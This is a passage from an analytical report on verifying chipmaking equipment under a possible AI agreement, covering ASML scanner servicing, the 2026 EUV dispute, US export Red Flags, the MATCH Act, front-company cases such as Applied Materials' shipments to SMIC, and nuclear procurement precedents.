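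### How long a machine can run without its maker

EUV scanners depend on their maker the most. They need constant upkeep from ASML's employees, according to The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*. If so, a stolen scanner would be of little use for production unless the thief had other people who could maintain it, though engineers could still take it apart to learn from it.

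Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. That interval doesn't establish how long a scanner would work without service. A plant might run one for longer with worse alignment, lower speed or more breakdowns, which could be acceptable on a secret line where output matters more than cost.

Independent engineers can also do part of the work. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites a December 2025 Financial Times article about Chinese plants that had upgraded older ASML deep-ultraviolet machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. The upgrades were enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. This is the best evidence that a hidden line could keep immersion scanners running without ASML, although those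 plants may still have used ASML for routine service.

Older dry scanners can probably last for years, since Russian plants were presumably keeping their PAS 5500s running with parts bought through dealers. Etchers, furnaces and cleaning tools are also easier to maintain, because a plant's own technicians already do much of the routine work.

| Tool | Evidence on dependence | What a gap in the vendor's service log would mean |
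|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Constant upkeep by ASML staff | The machine has probably stopped, or someone has replaced ASML's staff |
| Immersion scanner | Specialised maintenance about every six months | Little after one missed service, more after several |
| Older dry scanner | Russian firms bought parts from dealers for nearly two years | Almost nothing |
| Etcher, furnace or cleaning tool | Plant technicians do much of the work | Almost nothing |

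The six-month interval suggests how often a hidden line might expose itself. A line with two immersion scanners would need about 12 services in three years. Suppose the operator can arrange 80% of them without ASML, and the others each lead to a request that ASML records. The chance of at least one such request would be:

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

This figure is too optimistic because it assumes that each service is independent of the others. An operator who has found engineers capable of one service can probably use them for the next. If there is an 80% chance that these engineers can handle every service, and the operator must otherwise turn to ASML, the chance that ASML receives a request falls to 20%. The size of China's independent repair industry therefore matters more than the number of services.

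### The dispute over a suspected EUV scanner

In spring 2026 ASML had to account for all of its EUV scanners, its most sensitive machines, at short notice. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told its senior executives in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of the scanners might have reached China. That would have been one of the most serious known breaches of the US-led controls. Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip* made the private meetings public in June, citing people familiar with the talks.

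ASML denied that any EUV scanner was in China. After an April meeting with Lutnick, it began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China." The company counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 it had decommissioned, none of them in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. ASML also wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity." It added that customers could not remove or relocate a machine without its help because moving one requires special handling.

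ASML also pointed to the size of its machines. An EUV scanner is about as big as a school bus and weighs around 180 tonnes, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one.

US officials were not satisfied. Several senior members of the administration, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML was not acting in good faith, including by sending Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems (Jacobs, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*). They refused to provide proof, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources. They also declined to say whether they had seen evidence of a complete EUV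 scanner in China, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions on that point.

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to argue that his government strictly enforced its controls. On July 2 he said it was not investigating the American allegation, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. He said any inquiry would be a matter for Dutch customs. Nobody had published evidence by then. Some people who had been briefed on the claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded", while many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China. Some of these experts thought components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies.

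The two sides may have been talking about different things. "Specially designed" is a term of export-control law, and a denial that uses it might not cover a part that fits both EUV scanners and other machines. The officials spoke of equipment related to EUV, which could include such parts. Without a list of the disputed shipments, outsiders cannot tell whether either side was wrong.

### What ASML's account is worth as evidence

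Few vendors could account for every machine of a given type as precisely as ASML can for its EUV scanners. The company has made only 340, knows where it installed each one and stays in contact with those that are running. If a MEMS plant obtained an operating EUV scanner, ASML would probably notice that the machine had gone offline at its old site.

This is ASML's account of itself, and the company had a commercial reason to reassure Washington. According to Zhang, China provided 29.1% of its net sales in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026. ASML says it can detect a loss of connection, but not how often connections fail or how it resolves each case. An inspector would learn more from the log of these interruptions, with the dates and the engineers' explanations. Finding an ordinary cause for each one would support ASML's claim much better than the absence of an alarm.

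Inspectors should check the 26 decommissioned machines separately. These presumably no longer send data, so ASML cannot detect a lost connection. Some may be in storage and others in pieces. Inspectors could visit them all, ask for proof that the company had scrapped any missing ones and trace the most valuable parts. If they instead visited 34 of the fleet's 340 scanners at random, they would have only a one-in-ten chance of choosing a single missing one.

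Parts are harder to trace than complete machines. A scanner has a serial number, a fixed address and a network connection, but a mirror or a pump may have passed through a supplier, a repair centre and a warehouse. ASML says its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' plants, but that would not account for a part that a supplier sold to someone else. A hidden line could not run on a few EUV parts, so this gap matters more for efforts to copy the machine, such as China's EUV prototype project, than for the search for an undeclared factory.

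The dispute also shows that a government will not accept even good records from a company it distrusts. Assurances from ASML and the Dutch government did not settle the matter, even with an ally. Rivals would need to agree in advance on who may see the raw logs, which machines inspectors may visit and what evidence an accuser must provide. Otherwise a state could repeat an accusation indefinitely without disclosing anything, and the vendor could not disprove it.

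### Why the claim does not extend to immersion scanners

ASML's document covered only EUV systems. ASML could compile a similar list for immersion scanners, but it would be less reliable because there are many more of them and other companies can work on them. Chinese plants are also among the main owners, and outside estimates for China vary too much to reveal a small production line. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number of deep-ultraviolet machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340.

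ASML's own list would be far more exact, but it would go out of date whenever independent engineers upgraded or moved a machine. Moving an immersion scanner is difficult because its optics and stages need careful realignment, but engineers who can upgrade these machines may eventually learn to move them.

An entry in ASML's installation records that puts an immersion scanner at a solar company's address would be very strong evidence of chip production there, since ASML has no reason to invent it. The absence of such an entry would be only moderately reassuring, because a scanner at the solar plant might be registered to a known chip plant 50 kilometres away.

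Service visits to the known plant could reveal that a scanner has been moved. If ASML's engineers arrive to maintain six scanners and find five, they will want to know where the sixth is. The plant could turn them away, claim to have sold the machine for scrap or stop ordering service for it, but each of these would leave a trace in ASML's records. An inspector looking for a hidden line inside a MEMS plant should therefore also study the service records of declared chip plants. Vendors of etchers and overlay tools could do the same check, though with less confidence because their customers call them less often.

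Service records could also show a change in how a declared chip plant uses its tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that the Chinese chipmaker Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai plant. In April 2026 the committee wrote that the plant was not on the Entity List and warned that it might have all its tools before governments agreed to restrict it. Vendors' engineers would probably have noticed the preparations before licensing officials did, because a plant moving to 7 nanometres needs better alignment and new process settings on its existing machines.

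### Red Flags on repairs and the rule on installation reports

US rules already require companies to ask some questions about machines after their sale. Under Red Flags 22 and 23, a company should be wary of a request for service or parts if a third party may have altered the machine for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. It should also be wary if the machine would have needed a licence to reach its present owner and the company has no sign that anyone obtained one.

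Suppose a MEMS plant asks an American toolmaker to repair an epitaxy reactor that the toolmaker sold to a chip company five years earlier. The serial number is recorded under a different customer, and someone has added a chamber for silicon-germanium. Before sending an engineer, the toolmaker should find out how the plant acquired the reactor and who altered it. As with Red Flag 20, it can refuse the job without telling the bureau. The plant could then hire a Chinese repair firm, which would have little reason to follow American guidance.

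A narrower US rule requires reports even when nothing looks wrong. License Exception RFF (restricted fabrication facility) lets companies send certain chipmaking items to some plants on the Entity List without applying for a licence for each shipment. The exporter must notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year how the plant is using the equipment. The notice gives officials time to object, the installation report gives them the machine's address, and the yearly confirmation should show whether the machine has moved or changed use.

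An AI agreement could apply the same three steps to every sensitive tool sent to a declared display, solar or MEMS plant. Some toolmakers are already expected to do this under the US rule, so the industry could hardly call it impossible. The agreement should also set a deadline for reporting machines that are still in their crates, because a report due 30 days after installation is never due if nobody installs the machine. A plant could leave a scanner in a warehouse for two years, then use independent engineers to set it up.

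Yearly confirmations are weaker evidence than installation reports. If the exporter only asks the plant whether anything has changed, the answer is no better evidence than the original end-use statement. A confirmation based on an engineer's visit, with a photograph of the serial plate and a list of recent repairs, would be much harder to fake.

### Service bans and the loss of the engineers

Many US legislators want to restrict service at Chinese chip plants, which would put this source of evidence at risk. In October 2022, the bureau restricted what US citizens and residents could do to support advanced chip production in China, and several toolmakers responded by withdrawing American staff from Chinese plants. By April 2024, the US government was also pressing the Netherlands to stop machine repairs in China, according to Fortune (2024).

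The argument for restricting servicing as well as sales is that a sales ban does little about machines China already owns. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that without limits on servicing, China's deep-ultraviolet scanners could stay in use indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. They want the rules to depend on what a machine can do, whoever owns it, so that an unlisted plant could not maintain a scanner capable of advanced work. That approach suits hidden lines, because their operators would choose plants that no government had listed.

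The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that the United States can barely check what happens to these tools. It quotes a letter in which House members of both parties wrote that inspection visits can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under security escort. An operator with that much warning could move or cover a suspicious machine. The committee concluded that Congress should restrict servicing as well as sales.

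But the same difficulty is a reason to keep the toolmakers' engineers, who routinely enter the plants. A ban on servicing would also encourage China to replace them. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein thinks that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter lithography. It could hire ASML's local employees, take the scanners apart and mine their data. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has also argued that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing technology, though his company would lose money from them.

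If ASML left, the most serious consequence for verification would be a larger Chinese repair industry. A hidden line needs engineers who can maintain immersion scanners without telling the manufacturer. Hundreds of scanners at legitimate plants would need such engineers too, so many people would learn the work, and the operator of a hidden line could recruit from among them. The absence of service requests would then be little evidence against a hidden line. The earlier calculation's 80% chance that independent engineers could handle every service might rise to nearly 100%.

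Supporters of a ban can reply that engineers are poorly placed to act as inspectors. ASML's staff in China work for a company that wants to keep its customers, and many are Chinese citizens who could face prosecution for passing information to a foreign government. A plant that suspected them of doing so might bar them at once. ASML itself could also be punished. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Beijing could react in a similar way to secret reporting. The engineers are useful to verification only if China has agreed to the arrangement, and their reports should then be an open condition of service.

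The engineers' value also depends on how well the ban would work. If it made scanners at known advanced plants fail within a year or two, someone who only wanted to slow China down might reasonably accept no longer being able to observe them. An inspector verifying an agreement would gain less from those failures, because the agreement would already cap the plants' legal output and the inspector would mainly be concerned about a line hidden elsewhere.

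### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The MATCH Act is the main bill that would impose these restrictions. Zhang reports that the Senate version would require licences for servicing designated Chinese plants and have officials deny those licences, in effect banning the work. In the House, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would require a licence to service any item subject to US export rules at a "key" chip plant. Officials would list these plants and review the list every year.

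In Baumgartner's text, countrywide controls on "chokepoint" machines, the kinds that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, also include a licence requirement for servicing them anywhere in China. An immersion scanner at an undesignated MEMS plant could therefore need a service licence too, which would close a gap in the Senate proposal as Zhang describes it. But the requirement would matter only if the plant asked a foreign company for help, which the operator of a secret line would try to avoid.

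Congress attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Beijing objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other China bills, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Dutch government was still trying to stop the MATCH Act in late November.

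In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Negotiators had softened the servicing provisions, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright from doing so.

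How officials handle these requests will decide whether the act helps or harms verification. If they refuse nearly all of them, the engineers will leave and the Chinese repair industry will grow. If they approve some on strict terms, each application will give the government a record of a machine, its owner and its location, even for scanners sold years before their export required a licence. Approvals could also require engineers to record the serial number, the address and any alterations by other companies. That would give the United States a more current list of Chinese scanners than its export licences do.

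The Chip Security Act, another bill in the same package, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's account of the two bills, the MATCH Act has no similar requirement for the machines that make those chips. Scanners should be easier to track than chips because there are far fewer of them and each stays in one place for years. ASML says it already monitors its EUV fleet this way. An agreement could make such monitoring a condition of sale for new immersion scanners, with an alert whenever one goes offline without notice.

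## How front companies hide the real buyer

Licence files, customs declarations and service logs all name a customer, but that customer may be buying for someone else. Which of these records are unreliable depends on how much real business the front company does.

When a trading company with no factory buys a machine, the licence file and customs declaration list a misleading buyer. The installation report is less affected, because the toolmaker's engineers have to go where the machine is. A working plant that buys for a sister site can pass every check on its name, address and products, but its end-use statement is false. If it later moves the machine, the toolmaker's installed-base list becomes wrong too. A newly founded manufacturer staffed by a restricted company may install the machine where it promised. The records of the machine are then correct, but the company's account of who runs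 it and why is false.

| Arrangement | Closest documented case | Record it makes unreliable | Record that stays useful | Red Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader with no factory | Russian importers of ASML parts | Buyer and end user in licence and customs files | Installation report, if the toolmaker installs the machine | 21 |
| Working plant that buys for a sister site | SMIC's connected buildings (sharing suspected, not shown) | End-use statement, and the installed-base list if the machine moves | Engineers' visits, parts orders | 27 |
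| New manufacturer staffed by a restricted company | Chip plants linked to Huawei (Huawei denies it) | Declared owner and purpose | Model numbers and installation address | 24 and 25 |

### Traders with no factory

Red Flag 21 covers orders whose final owner or user is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a distributor that does no manufacturing but orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customise or install. The distributor would not be able to use the machine itself, so the seller must find out who will.

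The flag works best for large machines. A toolmaker almost always has to survey the room before installing a scanner, so a trader would have to reveal an address. It works less well for parts, because reselling parts is a distributor's normal business. The Russian importers of ASML components, for example, were trading firms, and no one could tell from their names which plants had the scanners. Brokers of used machines raise a similar problem.

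A display, solar or MEMS plant that orders in its own name doesn't trigger Red Flag 21, because it has a factory, but an order from an import agent does. Many honest Chinese plants use agents, so the agent can often resolve the flag by naming the plant. The seller then has to ask whether that plant needs the tool, which is the subject of Red Flag 20. If the agent names a solar factory as the user of a 300 mm overlay tool, the answer is more suspicious than the original order.

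### A known buyer and an indirect route

In the largest recent enforcement case over chipmaking tools, the seller knew who the buyer was. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) concerns ion implanters that Applied Materials sold to SMIC. The company used to build the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them straight to China in containers marked with SMIC's name, while an enclosure and a wafer-handling unit came separately from Singapore. In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence for such sales, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

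The company had been preparing another route since that spring. It began building the modules in Gloucester, then sent them and the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled and tested them before they were shipped to SMIC. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it made 54 such shipments without licences, worth about $118.5 million. The bureau also charged it with two attempted shipments of $3.9 million each.

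Applied Materials had concluded that the work in South Korea made the implanters foreign products, outside the US rules. The bureau disagreed, because the company had started building them in the United States for SMIC's orders and nearly all the parts had come from there. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations, as does the bureau's order. In February 2026 the company admitted the violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. This was the legal maximum, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company must also conduct two audits of its exports of chipmaking tools to China.

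An analyst who looked only at US exports would probably have seen the modules going to South Korea, a normal destination for chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, the seller, had records showing that they were bound for SMIC. Its export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment passed an internal checklist. An inspector could have used a log of those overrides to find the disputed machines. While shipping through South Korea, the company also applied for licences to ship directly to SMIC, so the government knew what SMIC wanted.

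The shipments took a long time to become public. Reuters reported in 2023 that Applied Materials was under criminal investigation (Freifeld and Ward, 2026, *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*), and the settlement came almost five years after the first shipment. Money helps explain why the company took the risk. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, and SMIC's other suppliers were offering immediate delivery.

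The case depended on SMIC being on the Entity List. Ion implanters of this type are in a low control category, and an unlisted MEMS plant could normally have bought them without a licence. Those sales would probably have been legal, so nobody would have investigated them.

### A plant that shares its tools

SMIC also has two chip plants that US law treats as separate but that can work as one. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article, describes a wafer bridge where an automated overhead track carries wafers from one building to the other. The United States had put one building on the Entity List for advanced logic. The other could import many tools freely because its declared products were older chips.

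Patel and colleagues infer, but do not prove, that SMIC used the second building's tools for advanced chips, based on the track connecting the two buildings. The inference is reasonable because a company would build such a track only to move wafers across it, but it might also do so to balance the load between two lines making older chips.

If SMIC did share the tools, their records would still look normal. The wafers would move while each machine stayed at the address in the licence file, where the toolmaker's engineers would find it on every visit. An inspector would have to look at how heavily the plant used the machines. If a plant declared 2,000 wafers a month but ordered enough spare parts for 6,000, the difference would need an explanation.

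The bureau addressed connected buildings in Red Flag 27, about five weeks after the article appeared. If a bridge, tunnel or other link joins a plant to one that makes advanced chips, the seller must treat both as one facility. The seller can resolve the flag only by getting an advisory opinion from the bureau confirming that the first plant's production is not advanced.

The flag would mean something different at each kind of non-logic plant. Panel factories move large sheets of glass and solar factories move nearly square wafers, so neither has an obvious use for a track that carries round 300 mm wafers to a chip plant. A micro-OLED maker might have one, because it could receive finished backplanes from a neighboring chip plant. A MEMS maker might also link its sensor line to a line for readout chips, but those chips usually use technology too old for the flag to apply. The company that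 installed the track would know which rooms it connects, so its records are also worth requesting.

Red Flag 27 has two weaknesses against a secret line. The seller must know that the neighbouring building makes advanced chips, which a secret line would conceal. The two buildings must also be physically connected. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up that makes gallium nitride chips, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. (PXW is not the same company as Pengxinxu.) They also found a Shenzhen Pensun plant beside a SMIC plant. Without a physical connection, Red Flag 27 wouldn't apply to either pair.

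Pengjin is the closest published parallel to a non-logic plant used as cover. It declared a product other than logic chips, and Patel and colleagues say it could import nearly all the Western tools needed to make 7-nanometre chips. They cite its location and its alleged link to Huawei as evidence, but they do not document any tool or wafer being moved across the street.

A real company's orders can look normal even when the chips are for someone else, as a case involving chips rather than tools shows. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through Chinese chip designers, including Sophgo, which had products of its own. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The matter became public in October 2024 after TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside, so the evidence came from the finished product, not the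 orders.

### New firms with familiar managers

Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, PXW, Pensun and the memory maker SwaySure as parts of a network that Huawei controls with state support. They estimate that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The network had spent almost nothing in 2022. They drew on corporate links, company reports and satellite photographs, and said the photographs took little time to find.

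Huawei denies that the network exists. The allegation has since grown to cover at least 11 plants behind state-owned fronts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). Li's *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (2026) reports that Huawei is working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a memory plant in Shenzhen. The toolmakers' sales data obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP show that SwaySure was a major customer, but not that Huawei controls it. Patel and colleagues were also writing to persuade Washington to tighten its rules.

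Even if the whole account is right, outsiders noticed this network because it was enormous, and news organisations were reporting on it by 2023. Equipping one hidden line with $1 billion of tools would take only about a seventh of the network's estimated spending in a single year. The companies also called themselves chipmakers, so their purchases of chipmaking tools needed no explanation.

Red Flags 24 and 25 concern companies that take over a restricted firm's work. Red Flag 24 applies when a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders, such as the heads of its process engineering teams, overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. The warning is stronger if the seller once supplied the listed company with the same kind of item. A toolmaker's sales staff and engineers may notice the overlap because they recognise people they used to deal with.

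An overlap in staff proves much less at a MEMS plant than at a new logic company. In 2018 SMIC helped found a company in Shaoxing, now called United Nova Technology, that makes MEMS devices and power chips. SMIC had made both itself, so its former engineers were a natural choice to run the company. A seller should ask what the engineers did before. A former leader of SMIC's MEMS etching team would fit at a MEMS plant, but a team leader for 7-nanometre lithography would be hard to explain there and even harder to explain at a solar plant.

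Red Flag 25 depends on the order rather than the people, and applies when a new customer asks for an item or service that the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List. Suppose a toolmaker once altered an etching chamber for SMIC's transistor fins, and a MEMS firm it has never dealt with asks for the same version. The MEMS firm's real production would not explain the request. Red Flag 25 is therefore the most useful of the four at a plant with a legitimate business, provided that the toolmaker keeps its design history and the sales staff check it. It cannot help with standard models, which are the same for every customer.

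Both flags cover only new customers, so a display maker that has bought from the same supplier for 15 years would not strictly trigger either, even if it hired a team from SMIC last month. They also depend on the Entity List, which contains no American chipmakers and would be of little use in an agreement that bound the United States as well as China. A treaty body could replace the list with its own register of declared logic chipmakers and apply both flags to existing customers as well as new ones.

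### Who owns the buyer

Governments can also check who owns a buyer instead of waiting for a seller to recognise the people behind it. Before the Affiliates Rule, with its 50% ownership test, US restrictions on a listed company covered only the parts of it that were not legally distinct, such as branch offices, as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains.

According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau designed the 50% test to match the Treasury Department's long-standing practice for financial sanctions. The test includes indirect ownership. Suppose a listed chipmaker owns 60% of a holding company that owns 55% of a MEMS plant. The chipmaker's economic share of the plant is only 33% (0.60 × 0.55), but under the Treasury's approach the plant is covered because each owner in the chain holds a majority. If the chipmaker instead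 owned 40% of a holding company that owned the whole plant, the plant would be outside the rule, even though the chipmaker's economic share would be higher, at 40%.

A seller that cannot work out the ownership percentages must apply the strictest relevant licence requirements, according to Thompson Coburn (2025). This part of the rule would help most against front companies, because unclear ownership would become a reason to apply for a licence.

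The rule applied for only about six weeks before the trade truce of November 2025 suspended it and restored the older test. In return, Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS extended the suspension without changing the rule or considering the public comments on it, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so the 50% test will return in its original form after January 10, 2027 unless officials act again.

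The 50% test would miss the arrangement that critics attribute to Huawei, which may own no stake in a plant that it staffs and supplies with orders. SMIC also owns well under half of United Nova Technology. Ownership records are useful mainly for prompting other questions, such as who appoints the managers, who lends the money and who buys the chips.

US regulators use a simpler test for some other goods. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts AI chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller can find out where a parent company is based much more easily than it can trace a chain of ownership percentages. For tools going to plants in China, however, the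 test would cover nearly every domestic buyer, so it would work like a countrywide licence requirement and could not distinguish a MEMS firm from a front for SMIC.

Authorities can take years to act on a link between a subsidiary and its blacklisted parent, even when the link is well known. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, and its Silicon Valley office soon changed its sign to Aivres, the name of a new US subsidiary. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The exports were computers, not chipmaking tools, and some of the trade may have been legal. Reporters traced the network by combining thousands of shipment records, company documents and supply contracts, because no single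 type of record would have been enough.

### How long nuclear buyers went unnoticed

Secret nuclear programmes relied on front companies for decades, and their purchases often went unnoticed for years. Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium in the early 1980s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the decade without finding it. The agency learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, from a defector, captured documents and inspections without the usual limits.

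Iraq also bought a real manufacturer. In 1987 an Iraqi-controlled company in London acquired Matrix Churchill, which made computer-controlled lathes in Coventry and had many ordinary customers. In its export licence applications, the firm said the lathes were for civilian engineering. British intelligence learned from people inside the firm that lathes were going to Iraqi weapons factories, but ministers kept approving exports, partly to protect the source. The Iraqi ownership was also widely known. Officials already knew enough to stop these sales, so better records would not have prevented them.

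A seller exposed another Iraqi purchase almost immediately. In 1988 a London trading company asked a California manufacturer for capacitors suitable for nuclear detonators. The manufacturer told US customs officers, whose undercover operation led to arrests at Heathrow Airport in March 1990. A British court convicted two people, but an appeal court later overturned the verdicts. Red Flags are meant to produce this kind of exposure, which happened here because the seller recognised an unusual specification and reported it instead of just declining the order.

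The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan lasted longer. It began supplying centrifuge technology to Iran in the late 1980s and to Libya in 1997, and became public only in 2003 and 2004. It had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a Malaysian factory that also did ordinary precision engineering. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the factory's managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence had been following the network with the help of informants, and in October 2003 the authorities stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying the parts to Libya.

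| Purchases | Time before they became public | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment, from the early 1980s | About nine years | A war, a defector and captured documents |
| Capacitors for Iraq, 1988 | About 18 months, with customs officers watching | The seller's report |
| Khan network's supplies to Libya, from 1997 | About six years | Informants and the seizure of a ship |
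| Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC, from 2021 | Over two years | A government investigation, then Reuters |

These cases probably make detection look quicker than it was, because they exclude purchases that were never discovered. No public account of the nuclear cases credits the discovery to an official's routine review of licences or customs forms. The records were most useful after discovery, when investigators knew what to look for and could trace the suppliers.

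Chipmaking tools should be easier to trace than the goods the nuclear buyers sought. Those buyers wanted metal, electronics and machine tools from many firms, and many of those firms had no further contact with the goods. A hidden logic line needs complete machines from a small group of toolmakers, which usually install them. But a toolmaker can only report that the tools don't match the plant's stated product if someone has told it what that product is.

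After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that many states have since adopted. It requires them to report exports of listed nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency, including where the buyer intends to use the equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm the details. Companies also voluntarily report suspicious enquiries to the agency. An AI agreement could copy both measures and require export reports to include each machine's serial number. The importing state's confirmation would be of little use if that state was running the hidden line, so inspectors would still need to see some of the machines themselves.

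## Second-hand, stockpiled and domestically made tools

If exporters had to report the serial number of every chipmaking tool they shipped, inspectors would learn of new machines that entered a country after an agreement began, but not of machines resold between plants in the country, stockpiled before the agreement, or built by a Chinese toolmaker. Someone building a hidden line would probably try these sources first for any tool that was hard to explain.

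### How a used machine changes hands

Most used machines come from chipmakers, which sell old tools when they move to a newer process. SurplusGLOBAL (2026), a South Korean dealer, says it has traded more than 60,000 units in 26 years, or about 2,300 a year. Leasing firms and banks sell machines they financed, for instance after a borrower fails. International banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), and sales on the Chinese platform Alibaba Auction included older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Brokers match buyers with sellers, sometimes without owning the machine. Toolmakers also refurbish and resell some of their older models.

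The trade in second-hand tools is much smaller than the market for new equipment. *Growth Opportunities in the $10.6 Billion Used Semiconductor Equipment Market, 2026-2030* (2026), a press release for a market-research report, estimates it at $4.55 billion in 2025, about 3% of that year's equipment sales, and forecasts $10.59 billion by 2030. Many sales are private, so any such figure is rough.

In an online auction in May 2026, the dealer SurplusGLOBAL sold used machines for packaging and testing finished chips to bidders from China, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Buyers could see photographs and each machine's manufacturer, model and specifications, and could arrange an inspection. The dealer recorded who viewed, followed and bid on the machines. It plans more than ten further auctions, some of them for wafer-processing machines. A solar company's losing bid on an overlay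 tool would be the same kind of evidence as a refused licence application, and the dealer would probably hold the only record of it.

After a used machine is sold, technicians purge toxic gases from it, clean its chambers, take it apart and crate it. A refurbisher replaces worn parts, updates the controls and sometimes converts the machine to another wafer size. Engineers then install it at the new plant much as they would a new one. The toolmaker could learn of the sale at several points, but the parties can usually avoid telling it.

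| Step | How the toolmaker could find out | How the parties could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the old plant | The seller hires its engineers, or a remote connection goes dead | Hire contractors and report the machine as retired |
| Refurbishment | The refurbisher orders new parts for that serial number | Use parts from dismantled machines |
| Installation at the new plant | The buyer asks it to install the machine or transfer the software licence | Hire independent engineers and run the old software |
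| Operation | The new owner orders repairs or upgrades | Use a local repair firm |

Software licences can help reveal second-hand sales because toolmakers often license software only to the original owner. A new owner who wants updates therefore has to contact the toolmaker, but one who is content with the old version does not. An agreement would catch more sales by requiring sellers to report each machine's serial number, buyer and destination, which are normally in the sales papers already.

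### Which suspicious tools come up for sale

Most of the tools that would look out of place at a non-logic plant are too new to be common on the second-hand market. SurplusGLOBAL says that spare parts shortages increasingly affect 300 mm machines made before 2010, which suggests that much of the 300 mm equipment in circulation is that old. The grades below are the ones given earlier, and the judgements about supply are inferred from when each process entered production.

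| Tool | Grade as evidence | Likely second-hand supply |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner | Very strong | Scarce. The earliest date from the mid-2000s, and most owners still need theirs |
| Selective silicon-germanium etcher | Very strong | Almost none. Gate-all-around chips entered production only in 2022 |
| Silicon-germanium epitaxy | Strong | Some, since processors have used the material since 2003 |
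| Atomic layer deposition for high-k gates | Strong | Some, since processors have used these gates since 2007 |
| Overlay metrology accurate to under a nanometre | Strong | Scarce, although older and less accurate tools are common |
| Electron-beam inspection | Moderate | Some older models |
| Critical-dimension electron microscope | Weak | Common |

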